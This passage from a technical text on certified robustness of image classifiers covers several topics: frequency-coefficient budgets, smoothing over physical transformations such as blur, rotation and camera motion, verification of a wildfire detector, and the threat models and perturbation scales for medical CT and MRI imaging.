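The first of the projection's two benefits is for ℓ2 budgets. Noise in all n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, but projection reduces this to about σ√r while the image keeps nearly all its length. In principle, σ can therefore grow by a factor of √(n/r) before the noise obscures the image. Keeping 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel gives a factor of 2.26. Networks trained with half that factor, or 1.13 times the usual noise, worked best in the reported tests. With a certified accuracy of at least 35% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, these networks had a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the best earlier smoothing method. The earlier method was better at very small radii because the projection discards some detail.

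The second benefit is for ℓ∞ budgets on coefficients. Work in DCT coordinates, and let an attacker add c to the coefficients, with no entry larger than ε. The classifier sees only Πc. The most that the projection can leave of such a change is

‖Πc‖₂ ≤ ε‖Π‖∞→2, where ‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest ‖Πc‖₂ when every entry of c is between −1 and 1.

This is an operator norm that measures its input in ℓ∞ and its output in ℓ2. If g has a certified ℓ2 radius of R, its label stays the same for every coefficient change up to

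ε = R / ‖Π‖∞→2.

Without a projection the norm is √n, which gives the usual conversion. For a projection onto r dimensions it lies between √r and √n.

Computing this norm exactly is NP-hard, and a certificate needs an upper bound on it, so searching for a bad c is not enough. The bound that Awasthi and colleagues use has a short proof. Choose positive weights α₁, …, αₙ that add up to n. Divide each entry Πᵢⱼ by √(αᵢαⱼ), and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Then, for every c with entries between −1 and 1,

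‖Πc‖₂² = cᵀΠc ≤ λ( α₁c₁² + … + αₙcₙ² ) ≤ λn.

So √(λn) is a valid bound for any choice of weights. With equal weights λ is 1 and the bound is √n. The algorithm starts there, finds the entries where the eigenvector is too large, increases their weights and repeats. If it finds the best weights, the bound is at most about 25% above the true norm.

The projection should preserve the images and have a small norm. The norm is small when the subspace consists of vectors with few large entries. The procedure therefore takes some dimensions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, and the rest from a sparse version of that analysis, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. It tries several splits between the two and keeps the one with the smallest certified norm among those that reconstruct the images well enough.

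On CIFAR-10 this gave norms of 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39 for the three colour channels, and

√(17.45² + 17.51² + 17.39²) ≈ 30.22

for the whole image. The unprojected norm is √3072 ≈ 55.42. The same ℓ2 radius therefore covers an ℓ∞ coefficient budget 1.83 times as large.

| ℓ2 radius | Budget per DCT coefficient, no projection | With the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 4.2/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 8.4/255 |
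| 1.81 | 8.3/255 | 15.3/255 |

The last row gives the radius needed to cover the budget of 0.06 used in the attack experiments. This radius is still large, but much smaller than 3.33. By comparison, a proof of robustness to ℓ∞ pixel changes of 8/255 covers changes of only 0.30/255 per coefficient.

The factor of 1.83 applies only where the ℓ2 radius stays the same. The projection changes the classifier, so some images will have a smaller radius. Awasthi and colleagues compared full certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found a clear improvement for ℓ∞ budgets in the DCT basis. Their baseline was a smoothing method from 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since certified many more images with denoisers, and adding a projection to a denoiser might improve accuracy less.

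A simpler projection would keep the 200 lowest DCT frequencies in each channel and drop the others. Its norm is √600 ≈ 24.5, the smallest possible, so the factor would be 2.26. This projection might lose more of the image than the subspace Awasthi and colleagues chose, which has a reconstruction error of at most 0.0345.

The method gains almost nothing for ℓ∞ budgets on pixels. Because pictures differ in brightness, a useful subspace has to contain the uniform image, at least approximately. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε makes a change of length ε√n that lies in that subspace, so the projection does not remove it and the √n barrier for pixels remains. In DCT coordinates, the same change affects only one coefficient.

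### Certificates for part of the spectrum

An ordinary ℓ2 certificate still holds if the attacker can change only some frequencies, but a certificate that covers only changes to those frequencies might have a larger radius. Vote shares alone can't establish that larger radius, because the worst-case half-space can face in any direction, including one that involves only those frequencies.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) therefore also estimates the gradient of the vote share, which is how fast label A's share changes as the image moves. A half-space has the steepest gradient possible for its vote share. A measured gradient that is less steep, or that points mostly outside the subspace, rules out the worst half-space, so the radius grows.

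If the vote share has zero slope within a frequency band, the worst classifier consistent with this is a slab, which returns A between two parallel boundaries at equal distances from x. The certified radius within the band is then 1.27σ instead of 0.84σ at a vote share of 80%, and 2.58σ instead of 2.33σ at 99%, so the method helps most on images that ordinary smoothing can barely certify. These figures leave out sampling error, which reduces the gain.

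Sampling is the main difficulty. Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and close to a trillion for ImageNet. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the ℓ2 certificate needs only the lengths of the gradient and of its component in the subspace, which they estimate with 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. For ℓ∞ budgets, the number of copies needed grows with the number of pixels, and even 4 million copies gave only a small improvement on CIFAR-10.

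Their definition allows any subspace, but they tested only changes to an image's red channel, where certified accuracy rose significantly. The same formulas apply to a band of DCT frequencies. The gain would depend on the network, and the frequency experiments suggest it would be smallest where it matters most. An adversarially trained network relies on low frequencies, so its vote share probably changes fastest there.

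### Unequal noise and ellipsoids

An operator can also add more noise to some coefficients than to others. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, give the certificate for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_k on coordinate k. The label stays the same for every change c with

(c₁/σ₁)² + … + (cₙ/σₙ)² ≤ r², where r = ½( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

The proof divides each coordinate by its own σ_k, which makes the noise equal across coordinates. The ordinary certificate then applies, and undoing the scaling turns its ball into an ellipsoid. When the coordinates are DCT or wavelet coefficients, each subband can have a different tolerance.

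They compare ellipsoids by volume, using r times the geometric mean of the σ_k in place of the radius. This can be misleading because regions of equal volume can cover different perturbations. With two coefficients, noise levels of 1 and 0.25 and a vote share of 99%, the ellipse extends 2.33 in one direction and 0.58 in the other. Using noise of 0.5 on both coefficients gives a circle of the same area, with radius 1.16. An attacker who changes only the second coefficient, by 0.8, stays inside the circle but leaves the ellipse. They also use a stricter criterion, under which one certificate is superior only if its region contains the other's. This is the safer test when the attacker can choose the direction.

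Unequal noise doesn't remove the √n barrier either. A box with budget ε_k on each coefficient fits inside the ellipsoid only if

(ε₁/σ₁)² + … + (εₙ/σₙ)² ≤ r².

If the noise is proportional to the budgets, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a vote share of 99% requires noise with a standard deviation about 24 times the budget on every coefficient. *T-MLA* allows changes of 0.097 in the finest wavelet details, so the noise there would need a standard deviation of 2.3, on values that range only from −1 to 1.

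For attackers who change few coefficients, uniform noise may suit better. If the noise on coefficient k is uniform between −λ_k and λ_k, Eiras and colleagues certify every change with

|c₁|/λ₁ + … + |cₙ|/λₙ ≤ pA − pB.

This is a weighted ℓ1 budget. The distribution of uniform noise depends on the basis, so here the operator has to add the noise to the coefficients themselves.

With unequal noise, the certified ellipsoid flattens as σ_k shrinks to zero, until it allows no change in coefficient k. A projection that drops coefficient k instead allows any change to it, because the classifier never receives that coefficient.

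### Choosing the noise for each image

Eiras and colleagues go further and choose the noise separately for each test image to maximize the certified volume. Doing this naively makes the certificates unsound for the system as a whole.

Suppose the program picks σ = 0.5 for a photograph x and certifies "cat" within a radius of 1. An attacker submits x', at a distance of 0.3 from x. The certificate guarantees that the classifier with σ = 0.5 labels x' "cat". But the program optimises the noise again for x' and picks σ = 1, and the classifier with σ = 1 labels x' "dog". Each certificate is valid for its own smoothed classifier, yet the system has changed its label inside a region it had certified.

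The simplest remedy is to use separate images to choose one noise level per subband before any test image arrives, then keep those levels for every input. The proof applies as usual, though the noise won't be ideal for every image.

Eiras and colleagues keep the individual noise and use a memory-based procedure, which stores each certified region with its label. A later image that falls inside a stored region gets that region's label. If a new region would overlap one with a different label, the procedure shrinks the new region, so no point can belong to two certified regions with different labels.

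This restores consistency but has serious drawbacks, as they acknowledge. The system has to compare each image with everything it has stored, and its answers depend on the order in which images arrive. If an attacked image comes first and gets a certified wrong label, the clean original may later fall inside the certified region around the attacked image and get the same wrong label. Researchers who test on a fixed list of clean images won't see this problem, but it could arise in a public upload service.

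The same mistake is easy to make with multiplicative budgets. If the noise is proportional to each coefficient, it depends on the image and changes when the attacker changes the coefficients.

### Which coefficient budgets can be certified

The table assumes 32 × 32 images.

| Coefficient budget | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, orthonormal transform | ordinary smoothing | same radii as for pixels |
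| ℓ2, biorthogonal wavelets | smoothing with noise on the coefficients | uneven noise in the pixels |
| ℓ∞ on every DCT coefficient | projection and smoothing | 4.2/255 for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ with a budget for each subband | verifier with an inverse-transform layer | size of the network |
| a chosen band of frequencies | smoothing with gradient estimates | number of noisy copies |
| multiplicative | the same verifier, or smoothing | about 4% on a mid-grey image at radius 1.16 |
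| one JPEG step per coefficient, quality 95 | smoothing | needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.84 on a grey image |
| one JPEG step per coefficient, quality 50 | none in practice | needs a radius of 8.4 |

An attacker who edits a JPEG file can change each coefficient only by a whole number of steps. If each of the 1,024 coefficients of a grey image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10⁴⁸⁸ possible images. That is too many to check one by one, so a proof has to cover the whole box that contains them, including the images between the steps. The proof may then fail because of an image that no JPEG file can produce.

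The size of the box depends on the quality setting. With the standard brightness table at quality 50, changing all 64 coefficients of a block by one step produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 537 grey levels. A 32 × 32 image has 16 blocks, so with pixels scaled to [0, 1] the total length is √16 × 537 / 255 ≈ 8.4. Smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 3.81. At quality 95 the total length is a tenth as large, 0.84, which is below that limit. If the certificate is centred on the uncompressed original, JPEG's rounding raises the required radius to about 1.26.

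Smoothing can also treat the JPEG decoder as part of the classifier. The operator adds noise to the stored coefficients, decodes the result and classifies it. The proof then holds however the decoder handles rounding, clipping and half-resolution colour. With noise of one step and a vote share of 99%, the certificate covers one-step changes to any five coefficients. Covering all 1,024 would take noise of about 14 steps, which would leave little of the picture. The operator should also define these steps by a fixed table, because using the table in the uploaded file would let the attacker set the noise level.

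## Certificates for blur, rotation, weather and camera motion

Pixel and coefficient budgets limit how much a long list of numbers can change. Fog, a tilted camera or a badly focused lens can greatly change nearly all of those numbers, but one or two physical quantities determine how they change.

As with the striped picture earlier, shifting an image by one pixel can exceed any useful ℓ∞ budget, even if the image has only one edge. If a 32 × 32 greyscale image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 32 values by the full range, an ℓ2 distance of √32 ≈ 5.7. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers a shift of only about a thirtieth of a pixel.

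The alternative is to define the perturbation set by the physical quantities themselves. Let T(x, κ) be the image that results from applying a change with parameters κ to x. The set is then

{ T(x, κ) : κ in B },

where B is a box of permitted values, such as all angles from −30° to 30°. For uniform haze of colour C and density ε, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, use

T(x, ε) = (1 − ε)x + εC,

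so a density of 0 leaves the image alone and a density of 1 leaves only haze. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights from a bell curve whose width is the parameter.

A network that tolerates more haze than another may tolerate less pixel change. On one speed-limit sign, a small network tolerated haze up to a density of 0.62, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.002, about half a grey level, could fool it. A second network withstood three times that ℓ∞ change but failed at a haze density of 0.53.

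Some image changes have so few possible values that a program can try them all. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this for whole-pixel shifts in under 1.4 seconds per image. Rotation angles and haze densities are continuous, so a network that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still fail somewhere in between.

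### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomized smoothing can add its noise to the parameter instead of the pixels. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, classify many randomly transformed copies of the image and take a vote. For brightness, the system adds a random amount η to every pixel of each copy. If an attacker has already added α, the classifier receives

T(T(x, α), η) = T(x, α + η).

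The attack only shifts the noise by α, so the usual proof applies in one dimension and the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA). The √n barrier does not apply because there is only one parameter. With σ = 0.3 and a vote share of 99%, the label is safe from brightness shifts of up to 70% of the full range. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a 70% shift has an ℓ2 length of 271, while the same noise level applied separately to each pixel would certify a length of 0.70.

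Gaussian blur also adds up, if its strength is measured by the square of the kernel radius. Blurring by α and then by β is the same as blurring once by α + β. Blur can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the random blur from an exponential distribution, which gives a larger radius. If m is the average random blur, the certified limit works out at

m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − pA)) ),

or 3.9m at a vote share of 99%. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give 2.3m.

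### Why rotation needs extra work

After a rotation, most new pixels fall between old ones, so the program has to interpolate, usually by averaging the four nearest values. Each interpolation blurs the image slightly. Rotating by 15° twice therefore gives a different image from rotating by 30° once.

A row of five pixels shows the effect. Start with 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and shift it right by half a pixel, averaging neighbours:

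- one half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
- a second gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25
- a single shift by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

The two half shifts don't add up to a whole one, so the proof for brightness fails here. Li and colleagues go back to noise on the pixels and combine it with a grid of angles:

1. Rotate the image to N angles spread over the permitted range.
2. Certify each rotated image by ordinary smoothing, and let R be the smallest ℓ2 radius.
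3. Compute an upper bound M on the interpolation error, here the largest ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one on the grid.
4. If M is less than R, and all N images get the right label, every angle in the range is safe.

Step 3 uses a second, finer grid between the N angles, along with a limit on how fast the distance can change with the angle. For CIFAR-10, N was 556 and each gap had 200 finer points. At these points the image only has to be rotated, which takes under two seconds in total. Running the smoothing vote at all of them would take about 200 times as many votes.

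The program also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because pixels from beyond the border would otherwise cause sudden jumps. This removes about a fifth of the picture.

The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images per dataset.

| Change | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0 | 70.0 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4 | 61.4 |
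| Gaussian blur, kernel radius up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 (ImageNet) | 63.6 | 51.6 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6 | 30.4 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8 | 26.4 |

Smoothing improves both provable accuracy and accuracy under actual attacks on brightness. An attacker who can change brightness by 40% reduces an undefended ImageNet network to 18.4% accuracy. For scaling, smoothing provides a proof but lowers accuracy under attack. Under the strongest attacks tried, the undefended network kept 49.8% accuracy and the smoothed one 36.4%. An operator who cares about scaling and doesn't need a proof might be better off without smoothing.

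*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to further changes, such as pixelation and other kinds of blur, where applying the change twice is not equivalent to applying it once at a different strength. Certified accuracy is lower for these than for simpler changes.

### Writing the change as layers

Bound propagation can handle these sets as it handles a box of DCT coefficients, by adding layers in front of the classifier. Here the added layers compute T(x, κ) for a fixed image x, and the verifier takes κ as input.

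Haze is the easiest case, because the formula is linear in ε. Paterson and colleagues gave it to a complete verifier for two small traffic-sign networks and 30 images. They only tested contrast and blur. Their contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, but it can be rewritten as

0.5 + k(x − 0.5), with k = 1/(1 − ε),

followed by clipping. This is linear in k, and ReLU neurons can do the clipping, so a verifier could probably handle it too. Blur is harder, because the weights depend on the width through an exponential function.

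Mohapatra and colleagues built such layers, called Semantify-NN, for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. The table shows average limits for one CIFAR-10 network. Hue is in degrees around the colour wheel, and lightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Hue | Lightness |
|---|---|---|
| one ℓ∞ budget for all pixels | 0.19° | 0.0004 |
| a separate budget for each pixel | 1.7° | 0.001 |
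| extra layers | 21° | 0.047 |
| extra layers, range split into parts | 58° | 0.244 |
| smallest change found that fooled the network | 87° | 0.263 |

As with coefficient boxes, bounding each pixel separately loses the connection between pixels. Keeping that connection raises the hue limit twelvefold. These limits only rule out a switch to one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so limits that rule out every wrong label could be lower.

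Splitting the range matters because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, if one pass of a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of a digit tilted left and the same digit tilted right is a double exposure, which may look like a different digit. One pass over the whole range would then fail even if the network read every tilted digit correctly.

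A single pass certified rotations of 0.17° on average for a small convolutional digit network. Using half-degree intervals, each divided into 100 parts that shared most of the computation, raised the average to 43°, close to the 48° at which an attack succeeded. On a CIFAR-10 network, the same method certified 11°, while the attack succeeded at 31°.

### From camera pose to pixel values

Rotating a picture in its own plane is only one of the ways a camera can move. When it turns sideways or moves forward, perspective changes the picture too. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive a formula for these motions when the scene is flat. A homography is the map between two views of the same plane. For an ideal pinhole camera it is the matrix

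H = K( R − tnᵀ/d )K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, and n and d are the direction and distance of the plane. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. The new pixel in column u then takes its value from column

u₀ = x_c + f · ( f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ ) / ( f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ )

of the original, where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the central column. A similar formula gives the row. At the centre of the image this simplifies to x_c + f tan ψ, so with a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 1° moves the picture by 1.75 pixels. Interpolating the original image at that point gives the new pixel value as a function of ψ.

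That function is an irregular curve, and the verifier needs straight lines above and below it. For each pixel, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the value at sample angles and fit two line segments just below the samples.
2. Find out how far the curve dips below the lines between the samples. Let J(ψ) be the size of the dip and L a limit on how fast J can change. Between two angles a and b, J is at most ½( J(a) + J(b) + L(b − a) ).
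3. Halve the intervals in which this limit is still well above the largest dip found so far, and discard the others.
4. Lower the lines by the largest dip plus a small tolerance.

Suppose the dip is 0.01 at one angle and 0.03 at another half a degree away, and L is 0.2 per degree. The dip in between is at most ½(0.01 + 0.03 + 0.1) = 0.07. Halving the interval halves the L term, so the bound soon approaches the true value. The same steps give lines above the curve. The verifier then receives all the lines as functions of the same ψ.

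The proof depends on L being large enough. If L is too small, part of the curve may lie outside the lines, and the certificate may be false. Durand and colleagues adapted code written for rotations and other two-dimensional changes, and had to add a term missing from L, as well as some angles at which the slope can peak.

They tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table shows the share certified for turns of 0 to 5°.

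| Turn | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (in the image plane) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Those datasets have no camera data, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable distortions. The angles therefore correspond only roughly to real camera movements. For digits, the share of images certified against yaw falls from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°.

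### The runway classifier

The case study in the same paper is a network that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. Its images measure 32 × 32 pixels. It labels about 91% of test images correctly, and the study used only those images. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of them for camera shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for turns of up to 1°. The network had no robustness training, but its training images included random rotations of up to 10° and random perspective distortions.

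Durand and colleagues see practical vulnerabilities in these results, but the figures may be too pessimistic. From hundreds of metres away, moving the camera by 10 cm shifts a runway in such a small image by far less than a pixel. But the verifier lets each pixel take any value between its bounding lines, so it may reject a network because of an image that no camera motion produces. In the benchmark tests, the tolerance alone was 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, and a network without robustness training can easily fail when pixels change independently by that much. If the runway study used the same setting, the 16% partly measures resistance to pixel noise. Counting failures on images from actual camera positions would show how much.

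### Scenes that are not flat

The formula for a shifted camera is exact only if everything in view lies on one plane. This holds for a road marking or a sign alone, but not if the trees behind the sign are also in view. When the camera shifts, near objects move further across the image than distant ones and may hide them. Turning the camera about its own centre causes neither effect, so the rotation formulas hold for any scene, except for what enters at the image borders.

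Camera-motion smoothing, which Durand and colleagues discuss as earlier work, applies smoothing to the camera's pose. It does not require a flat scene, but it needs a point cloud, a list of the positions of points in the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) instead starts from a scene made of Gaussian splats, which are small coloured blobs, and computes limits on every pixel over a continuous range of camera poses. Both certificates apply to a three-dimensional model of the scene, so each scene needs an accurate model.

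A weaker guarantee doesn't need a model of the scene. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simulated robot arm whose fixed camera may drift by up to 1° and 1 mm along each axis. The team drew one random camera pose for each of 200 starting positions, recorded how much the arm's commands changed, and took the second-largest change as the limit. For a new random start and pose, the change will stay within that limit with at least 99% probability. This guarantee suits a mounting that loosens by accident, but an attacker who chooses the worst pose can exceed the limit. The team's training method lowered the limit from 0.191 to 0.111 in the robot's command units (medians of three runs).

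### veriFIRE and the learned blur model

Physical models are often too complicated for a verifier. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) describe such a case, involving an airborne infrared wildfire-detection system at the defence company Elbit Systems. From far away a new fire is practically a point, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, in a way that differs slightly between individual sensors. The sensor's maker supplies a function that computes the patch from the fire's position within the pixel (two numbers) and a blur width. The full model multiplies the function's output by the fire's intensity.

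That function comes from a simulation and contains operations that verifiers can't process. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network to approximate it and placed this network in front of the detector. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for all permitted values of the four parameters.

| Result | Blur, four parameters | Intensity, one parameter |
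|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 1,134 |
| Counterexample | 212 | 877 |
| No answer | 1,251 | 0 |

The paper's text also gives the number of blur queries as 1,698, although the results add up to 2,011. Each blur query had a four-hour limit, and a proof took more than two hours on average. The intensity queries tested whether the score can fall below its starting value as a fire becomes up to twice as bright. It can for 44% of the images, though the score may still be high enough to raise the alarm.

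The 548 blur proofs apply to the detector combined with the imitation. They also hold for the maker's function only if the two functions are close enough for every permitted set of parameters. Refaeli and colleagues checked the imitation on held-out examples and found errors below the sensor's noise floor, but the error may be larger on inputs they did not test. They leave verification of the imitation to future work.

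Even a proven error limit wouldn't be enough on its own, because if the score clears the threshold by a tiny margin, a small error in the patch could push it below. This is true even when the error is smaller than the sensor noise, since the proof doesn't cover fresh sensor noise either. Counterexamples are easier to check, because an engineer can put the four parameters into the maker's function and see whether the detector still misses the fire.

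### Changes that only roughly follow the model

Having few parameters makes it possible to certify such large changes, but also makes the perturbation set extremely thin. With one parameter, the set is a curve through a space of thousands of dimensions, and altering one pixel by one grey level usually produces an image off the curve. A camera tilted by 10° takes a new photograph, with new noise and perhaps different light, and the result won't exactly match the computed rotation. The brightness formula in *TSS* has no clipping, so it doesn't describe a camera whose bright areas saturate.

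A certificate therefore needs a combined set, with some room for pixel errors around each transformed image. For rotation this is simple in principle, because the method already uses noise on the pixels. If M is the interpolation error and r the ℓ2 length of the extra error, the label is safe as long as M + r < R. Li and colleagues certified such combinations:

| Permitted change | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
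|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6 | 30.4 |
| and brightness, ±20% | 61.4 | 26.8 |
| and any pixel change of ℓ2 length up to 0.05 | 55.2 | 26.6 |

An allowance of 0.05 is smaller than the error from rounding a rotated image to whole grey levels, which is about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. Smoothing over brightness or blur alone leaves no allowance, since it adds no noise to individual pixels.

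Extra layers let the verifier take the pixel errors as additional inputs, each with its own small range. The wildfire detector would need 25 more inputs, one for each pixel of the patch, and the verifier already runs out of time on 62% of the images.

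## Medical imaging

Tampering with a medical scan is one of the few attacks that fit fairly well into a threat model allowing only small pixel changes. Whether a certificate would rule out a successful attack depends on how large a change the attacker needs.

### Who could alter a scan

Scanners send their images over the hospital network to a central archive, from which radiologists retrieve them. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. They also tried a break-in at a hospital that had agreed to the test. At night, after the cleaners had opened the doors, they took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner and the network. They could reach this device from the waiting room, and it intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy.

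In one test, generative networks were trained to add lung nodules to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. After a warning, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A cancer-screening network was wrong about every altered scan.

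A more robust network would not have helped. Adding a solid nodule changes pixels by more than half the range between black and white, far beyond any usual perturbation budget. The altered scan also does show a nodule, so a network that detects one is classifying the image correctly. Hospitals have to prevent or detect the tampering, for example by encrypting data in transit and having the scanner digitally sign each file.

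Small perturbations are more useful to someone who has to deceive software. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung et al., 2018) describes an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles to get unnecessary surgery approved. The scenario is hypothetical, but the motive for such fraud exists. In a case that did not involve adversarial examples, a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

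The dermatologist could also submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. But retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could detect a substitution by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation leaves these identifying features intact. This is a stronger reason to keep an attack subtle than any that Gilmer and colleagues found for stop signs.

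Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers and attacked them with a pixel budget of 0.02, about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They computed the black-box attacks on a separately trained copy.

| Images and diagnosis | Clean accuracy (%) | White-box attack (%) | Black-box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 91.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 94.9 | 0 | 15.1 |
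| Skin, melanoma | 87.6 | 0 | 37.9 |

Adversarial patches reduced accuracy to below 1% in white-box attacks. Pasting in part of a real image from the other class left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%.

The evidence for the various attackers is uneven:

| Attacker | Motive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the hospital network | sabotage, ransom, politics | interception in a real hospital; altered scans deceived radiologists in a separate test |
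| Doctor who bills an insurer | payment for unneeded procedures | attacks on laboratory classifiers; the fraud is hypothetical |
| Insurer | refusing to pay for treatment | hypothetical |
| Drug company | a positive trial result | hypothetical |
| Patient | an insurance payout | hypothetical |
| Someone who sticks a patch on the camera lens | a positive result for every patient | digital patches only |

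Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each image as they take it. This would expose any later edit, but not a patch on the lens, which alters the image before the device computes the hash.

Noise and differences between scanners also change images every day. Nobody chooses these changes to cause an error, so a network may tolerate them even when they are far larger than the perturbation an attacker would need.

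### What 8/255 means on a CT scan

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small volume of tissue absorbs X-rays. The results are in Hounsfield units, with air at −1,000 and water at 0. Before a network receives the image, software usually selects a range of values, called a window, and scales it to [0,1]. Everything below the window becomes 0 and everything above it becomes 1. A pixel budget of ε therefore allows a change of

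ε × (width of the window)

in Hounsfield units.

| Window | Width | 8/255 in Hounsfield units |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 80 | 2.5 |
| Soft tissue | 400 | 12.5 |
| Lung | 1,500 | 47 |
| Full 12-bit range | 4,096 | 128 |

Radiologists usually consider an adrenal nodule harmless fatty growth if it measures below 10 Hounsfield units (HU) on a CT scan without contrast dye. With the soft-tissue window, an attacker could raise a nodule's measurement from 5 HU to 17.5 HU, making it look as if it needs more tests. Noise in a soft-tissue scan is often around 10 HU per pixel, so a doctor might not notice the change, even though the average over the nodule would be wrong.

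With the lung window, a change of 47 units cannot hide a solid nodule, which is roughly 850 units denser than the lung around it. But doctors estimate emphysema from the share of the lung below −950 units, and the same change can move a damaged area from −960 to −913, so it is no longer counted. With the full range, a change of 128 units can make fat, at about −100, look like soft tissue.

A paper that reports robustness to 8/255 on CT scans therefore has to state the window. An attacker can also alter a scan through its file header, which contains the scale and offset that convert stored values to Hounsfield units. Adding 50 to the offset shifts the whole scan by 50 units without changing any stored pixels.

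### MRI measures frequencies

The frequency attacks in earlier chapters transform a finished image, whereas an MRI scanner measures the Fourier coefficients directly, in k-space, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. Electrical interference, receiver noise and tampering with the raw data all alter these coefficients, so a budget on changes to them has a physical meaning.

With orthonormal scaling, an error of size a in one coefficient of a 256 × 256 slice changes every pixel by up to a/256. A large error of this kind appears as stripes across the whole picture.

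The reconstructed pixels are complex numbers, and the picture usually shows only their magnitudes. Taking magnitudes never increases the distance between two images, so by Parseval's identity, a k-space error of ℓ2 length r changes the picture by at most r, if the software scales both in the same way. A pixel certificate with a radius of 0.67 then covers every k-space error up to that length. If an error of that length is all in one coefficient, it moves each pixel by at most two thirds of a grey level.

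This relation doesn't hold in fast scans, which often save time by measuring only part of k-space, perhaps a quarter, and estimating the rest with software. Two slices that differ only in unmeasured frequencies produce identical data, so it's impossible to tell from the measurements which one is correct.

Suppose two plausible slices, one with a small lesion and one without, are a distance of 1 apart in pixel space but only 0.01 apart in the measured coefficients. A method that reconstructs both correctly has to turn a change of 0.01 into a change of 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. The same amplification can magnify noise or be exploited by an attacker. A method with a much smaller constant is more stable, but it can't reconstruct both slices correctly and may lose the lesion.

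The amplification also reduces what a pixel certificate covers. If a learned reconstruction has a proven Lipschitz constant of 100, a classifier's certified radius of 0.67 in pixels becomes 0.0067 in k-space. Without a proven constant, the pixel certificate gives no k-space guarantee.

Experiments have found such instability. *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost undetectable changes to the image or the measurements could cause severe artefacts. Some networks failed to show small structural changes such as a tumour, and some did worse when given more measurements. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found that methods without a trained network are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. This fits the example,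 because recovering detail that the scanner barely measured amplifies perturbations whatever the algorithm.

Randomized smoothing does not need the Lipschitz constant if the operator adds noise to the measured coefficients and treats the reconstruction as part of the classifier, as with the JPEG decoder. The added noise would resemble the scanner's receiver noise, which is roughly Gaussian and independent between coefficients, but the reconstruction would have to work with much more noise than usual.

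### A vote for every pixel

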